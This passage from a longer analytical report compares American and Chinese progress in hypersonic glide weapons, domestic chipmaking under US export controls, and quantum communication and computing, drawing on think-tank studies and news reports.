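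NASA also had a reason to reorganize that was unrelated to China. Two days before the announcement, its independent safety panel warned that the old plan involved too many firsts on a single mission. The panel also doubted that SpaceX's lander could be ready within a few years. Adding a practice flight in Earth orbit addressed some of this criticism but also delayed the landing. Despite the talk of moving faster, NASA's current landing date is about a year and a half later than the one announced in December 2024.

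## Why did China field hypersonic glide weapons before the United States?

The United States began flight-testing long-range hypersonic gliders in 2010, almost four years before China's first known test. American test flights then nearly stopped for years while China was working on the same technology. China paraded a finished weapon, the DF-17, in October 2019, while the US Army did not finish fielding its first until late 2026. Among China's older programs, this is the clearest case of an American slowdown.

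### How a glider flies

A ballistic missile carries its warhead high above the atmosphere and lets it fall along an arc. Once a radar has tracked the warhead briefly, a computer can predict where it will land. A glide vehicle also starts on a rocket, but usually on a lower, flatter path. Its shape gives it lift, so it can travel a long way through the upper atmosphere without an engine and turn as it goes. Its range depends on its starting speed and its ratio of lift to drag, as the physicist James Acton (2017) explains in *China's Advanced Weapons*.

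Hypersonic gliders fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or about a mile per second, as do long-range ballistic warheads. But defenders can't predict a glider's path, even though they can detect its launch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). They also have less time to respond, because a glider flies low enough for the curve of the Earth to hide it from ground radar until late in its flight. Tong Zhao's *Conventional Challenges to Strategic Stability* cites a Chinese military researcher's estimate that a ground radar could detect a hypersonic missile at an altitude of 40 kilometers from 800 kilometers away. At a mile per second, the missile would cover that distance in about eight minutes.

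How much this helps an attacker depends on the defense. The American system in Alaska and California is designed to protect the whole country by hitting warheads in space, and a glider could fly too low for its interceptors to hit. Patriot batteries protect small areas such as air bases and fire at missiles in their last seconds of flight. Acton thinks a glider might be easier for them to hit than a ballistic missile, because air resistance has slowed the glider by then. Most of the Chinese experts in Zhao's study believed the opposite, which may be one reason China wanted gliders for regional use.

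### American models and a Chinese missile

Acton thinks China's glider may have grown out of its DF-21C and DF-21D ballistic missiles, whose warheads steer toward a target as they fall. A warhead that generates more lift can glide farther, so engineers can gradually develop a steerable warhead into a glider. American gliders also grew out of steerable warheads from the 1960s and 1970s.

Many of the ideas came from the United States. In *Prompt Global Strike*, a study of Chinese technical journals, Lora Saalman found that Chinese researchers were using American programs as models in their articles on hypersonic flight by the early to mid-1990s. The title refers to an American effort to build non-nuclear weapons that could hit any target in the world within an hour. In 2003 the Bush administration told the military to draw up plans for such strikes, and Zhao found that Chinese publications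 on hypersonic weapons increased significantly afterward.

Most of the Chinese experts Zhao read wanted hypersonic weapons to counter American missile defenses and conventional strikes, the same threats that worried Chinese nuclear experts. Some argued that China had to master the technology just to learn how to defend against it. A minority wanted to compete with the United States for military superiority. In 2017 Acton suggested that China might not have settled on a use for its glider, and might develop it without deploying it, as it had done with the neutron bomb.

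Some accounts trace China's emphasis on such weapons to 1999. That May, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States called the bombing a mistake. Chinese leaders reportedly responded by giving more money and priority to advanced "assassin's mace" weapons, meaning ones that could surprise a stronger enemy.

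The link between the bombing and China's gliders is poorly documented. Acton's account of the program's origins doesn't mention it, and neither does Zhao's discussion of Chinese motives. Saalman found that technical papers on hypersonic weapons used "assassin's mace" for advanced technology in general, so an order to develop "assassin's mace" weapons need not have included gliders. Chinese engineers were also studying American hypersonic programs before 1999. The bombing may have brought them more money, but there is better evidence that Prompt Global Strike and missile defense prompted the glider program.

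### The two test records

The American tests involved two very different gliders. DARPA's HTV-2 was meant to fly about 17,000 kilometers, and the Army's less ambitious Advanced Hypersonic Weapon about 8,000. China's test glider, which American media first called the WU-14 and later the DF-ZF, flew much shorter distances.

| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | HTV-2 failed | No known flights |
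| 2011 | HTV-2 failed again; Army glider flew 3,800 km | No known flights |
| 2012–13 | No flights of either glider | No known flights |
| 2014 | Army glider's booster failed | Three flights, including one probable failure |
| 2015 | No flights of either glider | Three flights of 1,250 to 2,100 km |
| 2016 | No flights of either glider | One flight of 1,250 km |
| 2017 | Navy flew a glider successfully | DF-17 reportedly flew |
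| 2019 | New Air Force missile flew attached to a bomber | DF-17 appeared in a parade |
| 2021 | Air Force missile failed in flight tests | Glider tested from orbit |

The United States had one success in four flights from 2010 to 2014. China's success rate is less certain. In January 2016 the head of US Strategic Command, Admiral Cecil Haney, called China's latest flight its "sixth successful test". But his prepared remarks for another speech that day left out the word "successful", and Acton thinks he may have misspoken. The defense magazine *Jane's* reported that month that American officials counted five successes in six flights. No official verdict on the seventh flight is public.

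The exception was the test of August 7, 2014. Acton and two colleagues located the crash site using photographs of rocket debris posted on Chinese social media. It was outside the area China had warned pilots to avoid, and close to a hot spring resort in the Ordos Desert. Orange clouds over the wreckage suggested that the rocket still held a lot of unburned fuel, so the flight had probably ended early.

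The Chinese flights were also easier. They covered at most 2,100 kilometers, including the distance under rocket power, and most seem to have followed a nearly straight line. The U.S. Army's second flight was supposed to cover more than 6,000 kilometers. Outsiders also don't know what China wanted from each test. If a glider flew the full distance but landed ten kilometers from its target, American observers might count the test as a success while the glider's designers called it a failure.

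### Did China respond to the American gap?

Almost six years passed between the U.S. Army's successful glider flight in November 2011 and the next American success, in October 2017. Neither of the older American gliders flew during the last three of those years. If China had been following the American pace, it should have slowed down too.

China began flying its glider midway through the gap between American glider flights, and made five of its seven known flights after the American booster failure of August 2014. The first two Chinese flights were seven months apart, and the next five came about four months apart on average. This slightly faster pace is weak evidence that China was reacting to the American failure, because a single seven-month interval doesn't establish China's normal pace and test programs tend to speed up once crews have some practice.

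China made no known glider flights for about 18 months after April 2016. The United States wasn't flying gliders either, but it had stopped well over a year before China did, so China is more likely to have paused because engineers were turning the test glider into a missile that factories could produce. The DF-17 reportedly first flew in November 2017 and appeared in a parade two years later. The engineers may also have been fixing problems, since Acton noticed that the last two tests before the pause were the shortest and had gone back to straight flight paths, which could mean that something had gone wrong earlier. The DF-17's reported first flight came within days of the US Navy's test, too soon for either to be a response to the other.

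Chinese analysts knew about the American failures but did not believe the United States was giving up. Two researchers at a Beijing aerospace institute noted that both HTV-2 flights had failed and that DARPA had no third one planned, but concluded, "Obviously, abandonment is unlikely." Other researchers thought Washington would not quit just because a few test flights "fell into the Pacific".

Saalman found that Chinese authors did not treat any American program as permanently cancelled. They continued to analyze Blackswift, a cancelled hypersonic aircraft, and even the X-20 space plane, which the United States had abandoned decades earlier. One author at China's National University of Defense Technology wrote that American hypersonic space weapons were "already deployed", although no such weapons existed.

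The skeptics were right, however, that the United States had not decided to stop developing gliders. Its program had suffered failures and had modest funding, but its engineers were still working between flights. Chinese analysts could see the gap in testing but could infer little about how long it would last. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how China would respond to a deliberate pause. China might have behaved differently if Washington had announced one and Beijing had believed it.

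Saalman finished the study before the Army's 2014 failure, but Zhao's evidence runs to mid-2015. By then Chinese experts were writing that the United States still led in the technology despite major setbacks, and Chinese publications on the subject were still increasing. Some argued that because no country had secured a clear advantage, each would invest more in the hope of getting one. By that logic, an American setback would give China a reason to continue or even speed up. These writers were researchers and commentators, though, and the leaders who funded the program may not have shared their views.

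### Why the shorter-range weapon came first

China finished first partly because it chose an easier weapon. In the early 2000s the United States wanted to strike deep inside an enemy's territory, and its HTV-2 glider was planned to fly about eight times as far as China's longest test. A glider that travels farther has to start faster, which produces more heat and makes it harder to control and navigate. If China had put its glider on an intercontinental missile, Acton says, the higher speed would almost certainly have destroyed it.

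The DF-17 has an estimated range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers, enough to threaten American bases and allies in the region. China could also build on its DF-21 missiles and test the glider over its own deserts. Flights of several thousand kilometers would probably have had to end in the Pacific, as American ones did, and that could have caused political trouble for China.

The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) emphasizes accuracy. American gliders carry conventional warheads, while Chinese gliders may carry nuclear ones. A conventional glider has to land within a few meters of its target to be useful, but a nuclear one could miss by ten or even a hundred times as much. This explanation is less convincing for the DF-17, which China paraded as a conventional missile. If the DF-17's main role is conventional, Chinese engineers had to solve the accuracy problem too,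 so the shorter range is the better explanation.

The United States also changed its mind about which weapons it wanted. Over the years, planners considered putting conventional warheads on nuclear missiles, building gliders, and developing a new missile for submarines. In 2025 the Pentagon was still building prototypes to help decide which missions hypersonic weapons should have.

Wind tunnels probably helped China, but it is hard to say how much. In 2012 the Chinese Academy of Sciences completed the JF-12, a large tunnel that can reproduce flight conditions from Mach 5 to Mach 9 for about a tenth of a second. The United States had 48 important hypersonic test facilities and mobile assets in 2014, but a study for the Pentagon found that none could reproduce the full heat and pressure of a long flight above Mach 8. American programs also had trouble booking the few ranges suitable for long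 test flights.

Wind tunnels matter more to engineers who lack the computing power or reliable software to simulate a flight. China's Tianhe-2, built by the National University of Defense Technology, was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016, but it ran on American processors. In 2017 Acton still listed developing and validating design software among the obstacles to a long-range Chinese glider. A shortage of computing may have made Chinese engineers rely more on tunnels and short test flights, but it did not keep them from finishing the DF-17 first.

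### The American push after 2018

Progress by China and Russia led the United States to hurry. In April 2018 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's research chief, told the Senate that the United States had neither comparable weapons nor defenses against those of China and Russia. Congress passed a law that year to speed up development. The Pentagon put the Navy in charge of a glider that the Navy and Army would share, based on an Army prototype.

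Several American tests failed despite the urgency. The first flight of the complete Army-Navy missile failed in June 2022, and two flights planned for 2023 did not launch because preflight checks failed. The missile then flew successfully twice in 2024 and again in April 2025. The Air Force's glide missile failed three times in a row, then succeeded three times in 2022 and failed at least once more in 2023.

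The Army named its version Dark Eagle. Its first unit received launchers and other equipment in 2021 and was supposed to get missiles in the fall of 2023, according to Defense News (2025). The Army missed that date and then another at the end of 2025. That December, the Pentagon's test office said the weapon had yet to prove effective in realistic testing, Bloomberg Government reported in *US Army Says It's On Track to Deploy First US Hypersonic Weapon* (2025). On November 30, 2026, Forces News quoted Lieutenant General Frank Lozano as saying that the first battery was "fully fielded" (*Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*). His statement came three years after the original date and seven years after China paraded the DF-17.

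It is hard to tell whether the American push that began in 2018 made China go faster. The DF-17 was already flying before then, so the push can't explain how quickly China developed it. In 2021 China sent a glider into orbit and brought it down toward a target. This method could let China attack over the South Pole and avoid American warning systems that face north. The test came only three years after the push began, and China may have started work on it well before 2018.

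China has since deployed the DF-17, but the number is not public. It may also be preparing a glider for the DF-41, an intercontinental missile. The United States has one complete Dark Eagle battery, and more are on the way. Each battery has four launchers with two missiles each, according to DefenseScoop, so it can fire eight before reloading. Dark Eagle's range is 3,500 kilometers, roughly twice the DF-17's. TWZ reported in *New Dark Eagle Hypersonic Weapon Details Emerge* that Lozano said this was enough to hit mainland China from Guam.

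## Has China's drive for its own chips followed its deadlines or American export controls?

Besides running a rival semiconductor program, the United States has tried to slow China's by restricting the machines, software and chips that Chinese companies had been buying abroad. China had set targets and deadlines before most of those restrictions began, so its progress can be compared with both its own schedule and the American restrictions.

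The current program dates from June 2014, when China's cabinet published a guideline for the chip industry, four years before the major American restrictions. DigiChina's *Chips for China I* (2022) shows that official documents had mostly presented chips as a source of economic growth until 2013, when officials started to describe them as a matter of national security. A *People's Daily* article on the guideline warned that this might be the industry's last window of opportunity.

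The guideline took its benchmarks from abroad and called for the main parts of the industry to reach the advanced international level by 2030. China was also to mass-produce 32/28-nanometer chips by 2015 and 16/14-nanometer chips by 2020, according to a translation from The Wire China (2025). Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing by a length in nanometers, and a smaller number usually means faster and more efficient chips. The government also planned an investment fund of 120 billion yuan, DIGITIMES reported. The fund, known as the "Big Fund", raised 140 billion yuan ($22 billion), according to Nikkei Asia's *'Made in China' chip drive falls far short of 70% self-sufficiency*.

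### What the 70 percent covered

Made in China 2025, the manufacturing strategy of May 2015, is well known for a goal of making 40 percent of China's chips at home by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Chai, in *China IC self-sufficiency rate to reach 40% by 2020*, attributes this goal to the strategy, as do Nikkei Asia and, in a discussion of China's chip strategy, Inkster, Weinstein and Lee. Li (2026), in *Where has China's push for chip self-reliance taken it?*, instead attributes the 70 percent target to the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025.

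In the translation published as CSET's *Made in China 2025*, the 40 and 70 percent targets apply broadly to "core basic components and key basic materials", with examples from aircraft, trains, power equipment and household appliances. A summary by an American industry group, USITO's *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*, describes the same scope. The South China Morning Post reported that Li Yizhong, a former Chinese industry minister, also applied the target to key components, although he gave the 2025 figure as 75 percent. Chips are presumably among these components, but the strategy did not set a separate percentage for them.

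That fall, an advisory committee published the figures for chips in a technical roadmap. It expected domestic output to meet 41 percent of Chinese demand in 2015, 49 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030 (CSET's 2020 translation, *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*). It gave no rate for 2025, but a straight line between the last two figures gives 62 percent. In *Made in China 2025*, a scorecard by staff of a commission that advises the US Congress, Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) point out that these figures were projections and that Beijing calls the roadmap non-binding. They still score China against the figures because senior officials endorsed the roadmap.

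A new version of the roadmap in February 2018 raised the goals to 58 percent by 2020 and 80 percent by 2030, according to Ito (2022), *The Chinese Government's Financial Support for the Semiconductor Industry*. The new version also put the actual rate for 2016 at 33 percent, well below the 41 percent that the first roadmap had given for 2015.

### Why published rates disagree

A *self-sufficiency rate* is the share of China's chip demand that domestic production meets. The rate depends heavily on whether chips made in China by foreign companies count as domestic. *China-Based IC Production to Represent 21.2% of China IC Market in 2026* (2022), by the research firm IC Insights, valued China's chip market in 2021 at $186.5 billion and the chips made in China at $31.2 billion, a rate of 16.7 percent. But foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own many of the factories. Companies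 with headquarters in China made only $12.3 billion of the chips, or 6.6 percent of the market. The lower rate is probably more relevant to a government worried about sanctions.

Both rates may be somewhat too low. Many Chinese chipmakers are foundries, which make chips for other companies to resell at a higher price. IC Insights thought allowing for this markup would raise China's projected share of the world market in 2026 from about 8 to about 10 percent. The same adjustment would raise the 2021 rate from 16.7 to about 21 percent.

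Measuring self-sufficiency by the number of chips instead of their value makes a bigger difference. A country that uses 70 domestic chips worth 10 cents each and 30 imported ones worth $3 each is 70 percent self-sufficient by number but only 7 percent by value. China's factories produced 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015, according to *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026). Between 2020 and 2025 the number of chips rose by 85 percent, but their value rose by only about 48 percent, to an expected $33.6 billion in TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), or about 7 cents per chip.

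The 41 percent in the first roadmap must be based on a much wider definition, because it implies domestic output of $48.3 billion in 2015, more than TechInsights expected for 2025. The committee probably included sales by Chinese design companies whose chips were made in foreign factories, and perhaps the value of packaging too.

| Year | Rate | What it measures | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
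| 2015 | 41% | Local "value of output" | First roadmap |
| 2016 | 33% | Domestic output, method unclear | Second roadmap |
| 2020 | About 30% | Domestic supply, method unclear | Chinese authorities |
| 2020 | 15.9% | Value of all chips made in China | IC Insights |
| 2020 | 5.9% | Value of chips made by Chinese companies in China | IC Insights |
| 2024 | 33% | Supply from Chinese companies | Nikkei |
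| 2024 | About 14% | Value of supply from domestic companies | Goldman Sachs |
| 2025 | About 18% | Value of all chips made in China | TechInsights |

The IC Insights series, which uses one method throughout, rose from 15.1 percent in 2014 to about 18 percent in 2025. Comparing figures calculated by different methods can falsely suggest very rapid progress, from 6 percent in 2020 to 33 percent in 2024, or a collapse, from 41 percent in 2015 to 14 percent in 2024.

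### How China did against its targets

China missed its chip targets under every definition for which there is a rate. In 2020, even the Chinese authorities' figure of about 30 percent was far below the 49 percent in the first roadmap and the 58 percent in the second. If 70 percent by 2025 was a chip target, China missed that too. Blaugher and colleagues expected local manufacturers to supply about 30 percent of its chips by the end of that year. The output figures alone aren't enough to calculate a rate by number of chips, because they don't include how many chips China used. Chip figures also can't establish whether China met the 70 percent target for components and materials.

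Under the roadmap, Chinese companies were also expected to make half of the equipment for older generations of chips by 2020. Blaugher and colleagues found that Chinese companies' share of all chipmaking equipment was still 16 percent in late 2024.

It is harder to tell whether China met its 2014 goal of mass-producing 16/14-nanometer chips by 2020. Inkster and colleagues cite a report that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had produced a more advanced 7-nanometer chip by mid-2022. But in 2026 Chinese chip executives were still calling for stable production at 14 nanometers, so the industry had probably not mastered large-scale production of such chips, or at least not with Chinese equipment.

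Some of these targets were unrealistic from the start. The analysts Dan Kim and John VerWey, whom Blaugher and colleagues quote, found that the roadmap relied on "highly questionable assumptions" about how competitive the industry already was. The IC Insights rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points between 2014 and 2019 (*China to Fall Far Short of its "Made-in-China 2025" Goal*, 2020), so China was far behind schedule before the toughest American restrictions.

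### The American restrictions

In April 2018 the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to suspend its main operations until Washington lifted the ban in July. On May 28, Xi Jinping said that China could not get core technologies by asking for or buying them, much as the 863 scientists had argued in 1986.

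The restrictions then spread from single companies to the whole industry. In October 2018 the United States restricted sales to the memory chip maker Fujian Jinhua, whose joint project with a Taiwanese company stopped. In May 2019 it put Huawei, China's largest telecom equipment company, on the same trade blacklist. A year later it extended the Huawei rules to chips that foreign factories made with American technology. In December 2020 it blacklisted SMIC and largely cut off its supply of American products for making chips at 10 nanometers or below.

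In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. It persuaded Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, to impose their own restrictions, and it tightened its rules in 2023 and 2024. Washington has also loosened some limits. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful AI chip, the H200. But the five-year plan that China approved three months later still called for "extraordinary measures" in semiconductors. The plan is only weak evidence of how China responds when pressure eases, because the most important limits on equipment remained.

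### Did the controls speed China up?

China has spent more since the restrictions began. Nikkei Asia describes the second Big Fund, which raised about 200 billion yuan in 2019, as a response to tensions with Washington. The third, in 2024, raised $47.5 billion, more than twice as much as the first. But the 2015 roadmap had already recommended "phase II and phase III funds", and the three funds were set up five years apart. American pressure may have made the later funds larger, but it probably isn't why China created them.

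The events of 2020 are better evidence that China was reacting to American controls. Investment in the chip industry more than quadrupled that year, to 140 billion yuan. In August, three months after Washington extended the Huawei rules, the cabinet offered tax exemptions of up to ten years to factories making chips at 28 nanometers or below. Some of the money was wasted. Ito lists eleven chip projects that shut down or went bankrupt, including a foundry in Wuhan with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan. In October the planning ministry criticized companies that had entered the business without experience, technology or talent.

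Chipmaking equipment provides the strongest evidence that the controls sped up part of China's chip drive. Before the restrictions, a Chinese factory had little reason to risk its production on an untested local machine when it could buy a proven American or Japanese one. The controls blocked some foreign machines and made the supply of others less dependable, so Chinese toolmakers gained customers. Li cites estimates by China Securities that the domestic share of equipment rose from 4.9 percent in 2018 to 19.9 percent in 2023. The research firm MIR, cited in a June 2026 article on the Chinese news site ifeng, found that the Chinese share of spending on the main wafer-processing machines rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in 2025. For etching machines, which carve patterns into a chip's layers, it rose from 10 to 37 percent.

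The Chinese share of chipmaking tools also depends on how it is counted. Chinese tools made up about 35 percent of those installed in Chinese factories in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. They made up only 23 percent of spending, according to 이 (2026), in *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, presumably because they are cheaper. The same article attributes the faster switch to Chinese tools only partly to American controls, and also to a worldwide shortage of equipment.

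Foreign suppliers have begun to lose sales in China. The country's total spending on chipmaking equipment barely changed between 2024 and 2025, at about $49 billion, but sales there by Japan's five largest suppliers fell 12 percent in the year to March 2026, their first recorded decline. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales, the largest of the five, fell from a peak of about half in 2024 to 27 percent in early 2026. Some of that peak may have come from Chinese factories buying ahead of tighter rules. The memory chip maker YMTC now wants domestic suppliers to provide 70 percent of its tools, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026).

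Some of this growth has come at the expense of the toolmakers' profit margins. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that nine of the ten listed companies increased their revenue by 14 to 49 percent in the first half of 2026, but that most did not improve their margins.

There is less evidence that the controls increased chip output. The IC Insights rate rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2019, compared with about a tenth of a point before, but the firm had expected a faster rise. In January 2020 IC Insights forecast a rate of 20.7 percent for 2024, and a year later *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its "Made in China 2025" Goals for ICs* predicted 19.4 percent for 2025. The actual rate for 2025 was about 18 percent. Foreign-owned factories account for much of this output, so their slow growth could hide faster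 growth by Chinese companies.

Chinese companies' capacity to make older types of chips also grew quickly, although the American controls mainly targeted more advanced ones. Their share of world capacity for logic chips at 28 nanometers or above rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. State money and a huge domestic market are enough to explain most of that growth. The controls may still have helped indirectly by leaving companies with fewer other ways to spend their money.

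### What the controls held back

Huawei is the clearest case of a Chinese company going backward. Ito reports that its chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, could design 5-nanometer chips and had ranked among the world's ten largest chip companies by sales. Taiwan's TSMC manufactured its most advanced designs. After the United States cut off that supply in 2020, HiSilicon fell out of the top 15. Huawei later turned to SMIC, which made its Kirin 9000S chip with a 7-nanometer process. That process was an achievement for Chinese manufacturing, but it was a generation behind the one Huawei had already used.

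SMIC had to make the chip without the best equipment. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, use the shortest wavelength. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from selling them to China. SMIC therefore used an older type of machine and printed the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass adds cost and can introduce errors, which lower the *yield*, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Blaugher and colleagues judge SMIC's yields too low for it to easily meet all of China's demand this way.

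The restrictions also delayed work on less advanced chips. In August 2021, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the company was waiting for American approval of equipment for 28- and 14-nanometer production. Nikkei Asia blames such delays for part of China's slow progress toward its targets.

China would probably have been behind even without the controls. The leading chipmakers had decades of experience and specialized knowledge, and they kept improving while Chinese companies tried to catch up. Inkster and colleagues emphasize how hard it is to copy an EUV machine without that experience. Blaugher and colleagues conclude only that the controls "likely further delayed" advanced chipmaking. That seems right, but nobody has a good estimate of how long that delay was.

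China reportedly now has a prototype EUV machine. Li cites a December 2025 Reuters report that former ASML engineers built it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen by copying ASML's designs, with some components from used ASML machines. Beijing, which has not commented, reportedly wants it to produce working chips by 2028.

Chinese chip executives were more cautious in March 2026. Pan and Chen report that the executives wrote that different institutions had made breakthroughs in the light source, the optics and the stage that moves the wafer, but that combining these into a complete system remained a task for the next five years. The executives were asking for a coordinated national effort on lithography (Ma, 2026), so they had a reason to stress how much was left to do. Still, their account suggests that the prototype is far from a machine a factory could depend on.

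Judging by commercial sales, China's progress has been uneven. In 2025, its toolmakers had 10.2 percent of the world market for etching and cleaning machines and 9.8 percent for machines that deposit thin layers, but only 0.2 percent for lithography, according to *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026). In *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, Yu (2026) expects lithography to remain the bigger problem.

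American pressure thus seems to have increased China's effort while reducing its results, at least in advanced chips. Chinese companies are now spending money and engineers' time on making their own versions of machines they would rather have bought. That may pay off in the 2030s if the machines work. Until then, whether the pressure appears to have sped up or slowed the program can depend on whether one measures investment or output of advanced chips. Progress is also limited partly by technical difficulty. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the latest five-year plan calls high-end chipmaking an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up.

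### 80 percent by 2030

Thirteen leading chip executives proposed in March 2026 that China reach 80 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2030 and build a 7-nanometer test line using only Chinese equipment, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026). The 80 percent target matches the roadmap of February 2018, published two months before the ban on ZTE, though many people took it for a new response to American controls. China missed the roadmap's interim target for 2020 by a wide margin, but the goal for 2030 has not changed.

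The 15th five-year plan has few numerical goals for industry and doesn't appear to have adopted the executives' figure. Li quotes the Party's proposal for the plan as calling for "decisive breakthroughs" across the whole chip supply chain, which is not a measurable target. Pan and Chen note that the government's roadmap did not specifically mention lithography either. China may have more precise goals that it keeps secret, but it has publicly committed only to making the effort.

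The aim has also become harder to reach. Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025) notes that self-sufficiency now includes the machines and materials for making chips as well as the chips. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* calls local production of chipmaking equipment Beijing's top industrial priority, pursued on a "compressed timetable" because of the export controls. American policy therefore changed what China was trying to build, and probably how urgently, more than it changed China's deadlines.

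Those dates remain very optimistic. China would have to gain almost eight percentage points a year to get from the 33 percent Nikkei reported for 2024 to 80 percent in 2030. Goldman Sachs, which uses a stricter measure, expects a rise from about 14 percent to 37 percent over the same period.

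## Who has been following whom in quantum technology?

In chips, China was chasing companies with decades more experience. Quantum technology is younger, and the leader depends on the branch. Quantum *communication* uses single particles of light to send encryption keys, and China is far ahead in building networks for it. Quantum *computing* aims to solve problems that ordinary computers can't, and American groups have usually been first. Quantum *sensing* uses atoms and light to measure things like time and gravity very precisely, and experts disagree about who leads.

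### Pan Jianwei's network

Pan Jianwei, a physicist at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, has led China's work on quantum communication. He trained in the field in Europe, earning his doctorate under Anton Zeilinger, who later won a Nobel Prize, and returned to China in 2008. According to MERICS (2024), a German think tank, a team he helped lead had already sent an encryption key 125 kilometers from Beijing to Tianjin in 2004.

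In quantum key distribution, the sender transmits a secret key as single photons and then uses it to encrypt a message sent over an ordinary line. An eavesdropper who measures the photons disturbs them, so the two sides can detect the intrusion and discard the key. Small systems of this kind have existed since at least 2004, according to Inside Science, and China has built much larger ones.

China's quantum program was older than the leaks of June 2013, in which Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how widely the agency spied on foreign communications. *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (Federici, 2025), a staff paper for a commission that advises Congress, traces the first quantum satellite to a Chinese space science program of 2011 and dates the start of work on a link between Beijing and Shanghai to 2013. Pan has nevertheless credited the leaks with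 motivating China's quantum research, according to *Chinese scientists are at the forefront of the quantum revolution* (2019).

The leaks probably raised the program's priority. Officials drafted the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 after the leaks, and it emphasized quantum technology more than earlier plans did, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Quantum Leap (Part 1)*. Patent applications are weaker evidence. Federici notes that Chinese firms' applications in the field rose from under 20 in 2012 to nearly 40 in 2013, but half of 2013 had passed before the leaks, and many of the inventions must have predated them.

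China launched the Micius satellite in August 2016. Glass fiber absorbs photons, and a relay can't simply copy and amplify a quantum signal, so a satellite can reach much farther than a single fiber. In 2017 Pan's team used Micius to send entangled pairs of photons to ground stations 1,200 kilometers apart. On September 29 of that year, China opened the Beijing–Shanghai fiber link, and Pan's team used Micius for an encrypted video call with Vienna. The fiber link had 32 relay stations along its 2,000 kilometers and cost less than 600 million yuan ($86 million), according to PostQuantum, a website on quantum security.

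By August 2025 the national network covered more than 10,000 kilometers and reached 80 cities. Pan wants to use more satellites to offer a global service by 2027 (Ling, in *China’s ‘father of quantum’ says global secure communications just 3 years away*). But the network has a serious weakness. Each relay decrypts the key and encrypts it again, so anyone who controls a relay can read the key.

### A race with one runner

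The United States has only small test networks, including one of 124 miles in Illinois. The NSA advises against quantum key distribution for national security systems because of its technical limits and the special equipment it needs. American agencies prefer *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses new mathematical methods designed to resist quantum computers and runs on existing equipment. The US standards agency published its first such standards in August 2024. Another reason for the small networks, according to MERICS, is that private investors drive much of the American work and have been more interested in computers than in networks that depend on government money.

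China therefore expanded its network for more than a decade without an American one to catch up with. In Richardson's equation, the rival's effort, *y*, was close to zero, so most of the growth must have come from the domestic push, *g*. *Decade of Policy Support Drives Quantum Breakthroughs* (Cheung, 2026) gives the Beijing–Shanghai link as an example of infrastructure that the state built before there was demand for it. American spying helped justify the program, but its timing came from Chinese plans and Pan's team.

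China's quantum network shows that the country can keep a program going without a competitor, at least when the program is cheap. The Beijing–Shanghai link cost about 0.4 percent of what the first Big Fund raised for chips. The network doesn't show how China would respond if a rival slowed down or quit, because the United States never had a large quantum network program.

### The quantum advantage claims

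In October 2019, Google made the first claim of quantum advantage, meaning that a quantum computer had done a task no ordinary computer could do in a practical time. Its Sycamore processor had 53 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The task was *random circuit sampling*, in which the machine runs a random series of operations and outputs strings of 0s and 1s, some of which should appear more often than others. Sycamore produced a million strings in 200 seconds, which Google estimated would take a leading supercomputer 10,000 years.

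USTC answered in December 2020 with Jiuzhang, a machine that performs a different task, *boson sampling*. Light passes through a network of mirrors and beam splitters, and detectors record where the photons come out. In June 2021 USTC repeated Google's task on a superconducting processor, Zuchongzhi. The table draws mainly on *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) and *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026).

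| Date | Group | Task | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Google | Random circuits | 53 qubits |
| December 2020 | USTC | Boson sampling | 76 photons |
| June 2021 | USTC | Random circuits | 56 qubits |
| September 2021 | USTC | Random circuits | 60 qubits |
| April 2023 | Google | Random circuits | 70 qubits |
| March 2025 | USTC | Random circuits | 83 qubits |
| August 2025 | USTC | Boson sampling | 3,050 photons |
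| 2026 | Quantinuum | Random circuits | 98 qubits |

USTC took 20 months to match Google's first random circuit result and 22 months to match its larger one of April 2023. The 22 months is an overestimate, because it runs from Google's first online posting to USTC's journal paper. Google also spent 19 months behind, from USTC's 60-qubit result until its own 70-qubit one. Hangleiter describes these results as successive versions of basically the same experiment. The dates look more like two laboratories each needing about two years to build a better chip than like one following the other at a fixed distance.

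The 13 months between Sycamore and Jiuzhang are not a lag in the same sense, because the two machines performed different tasks and there is no way to convert a number of photons in one into a number of qubits in the other. Quantinuum's machine is also hard to compare with the others because any of its trapped ions can interact with any other, while qubits on Google's and USTC's chips interact only with their neighbors.

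### Competition from ordinary computers

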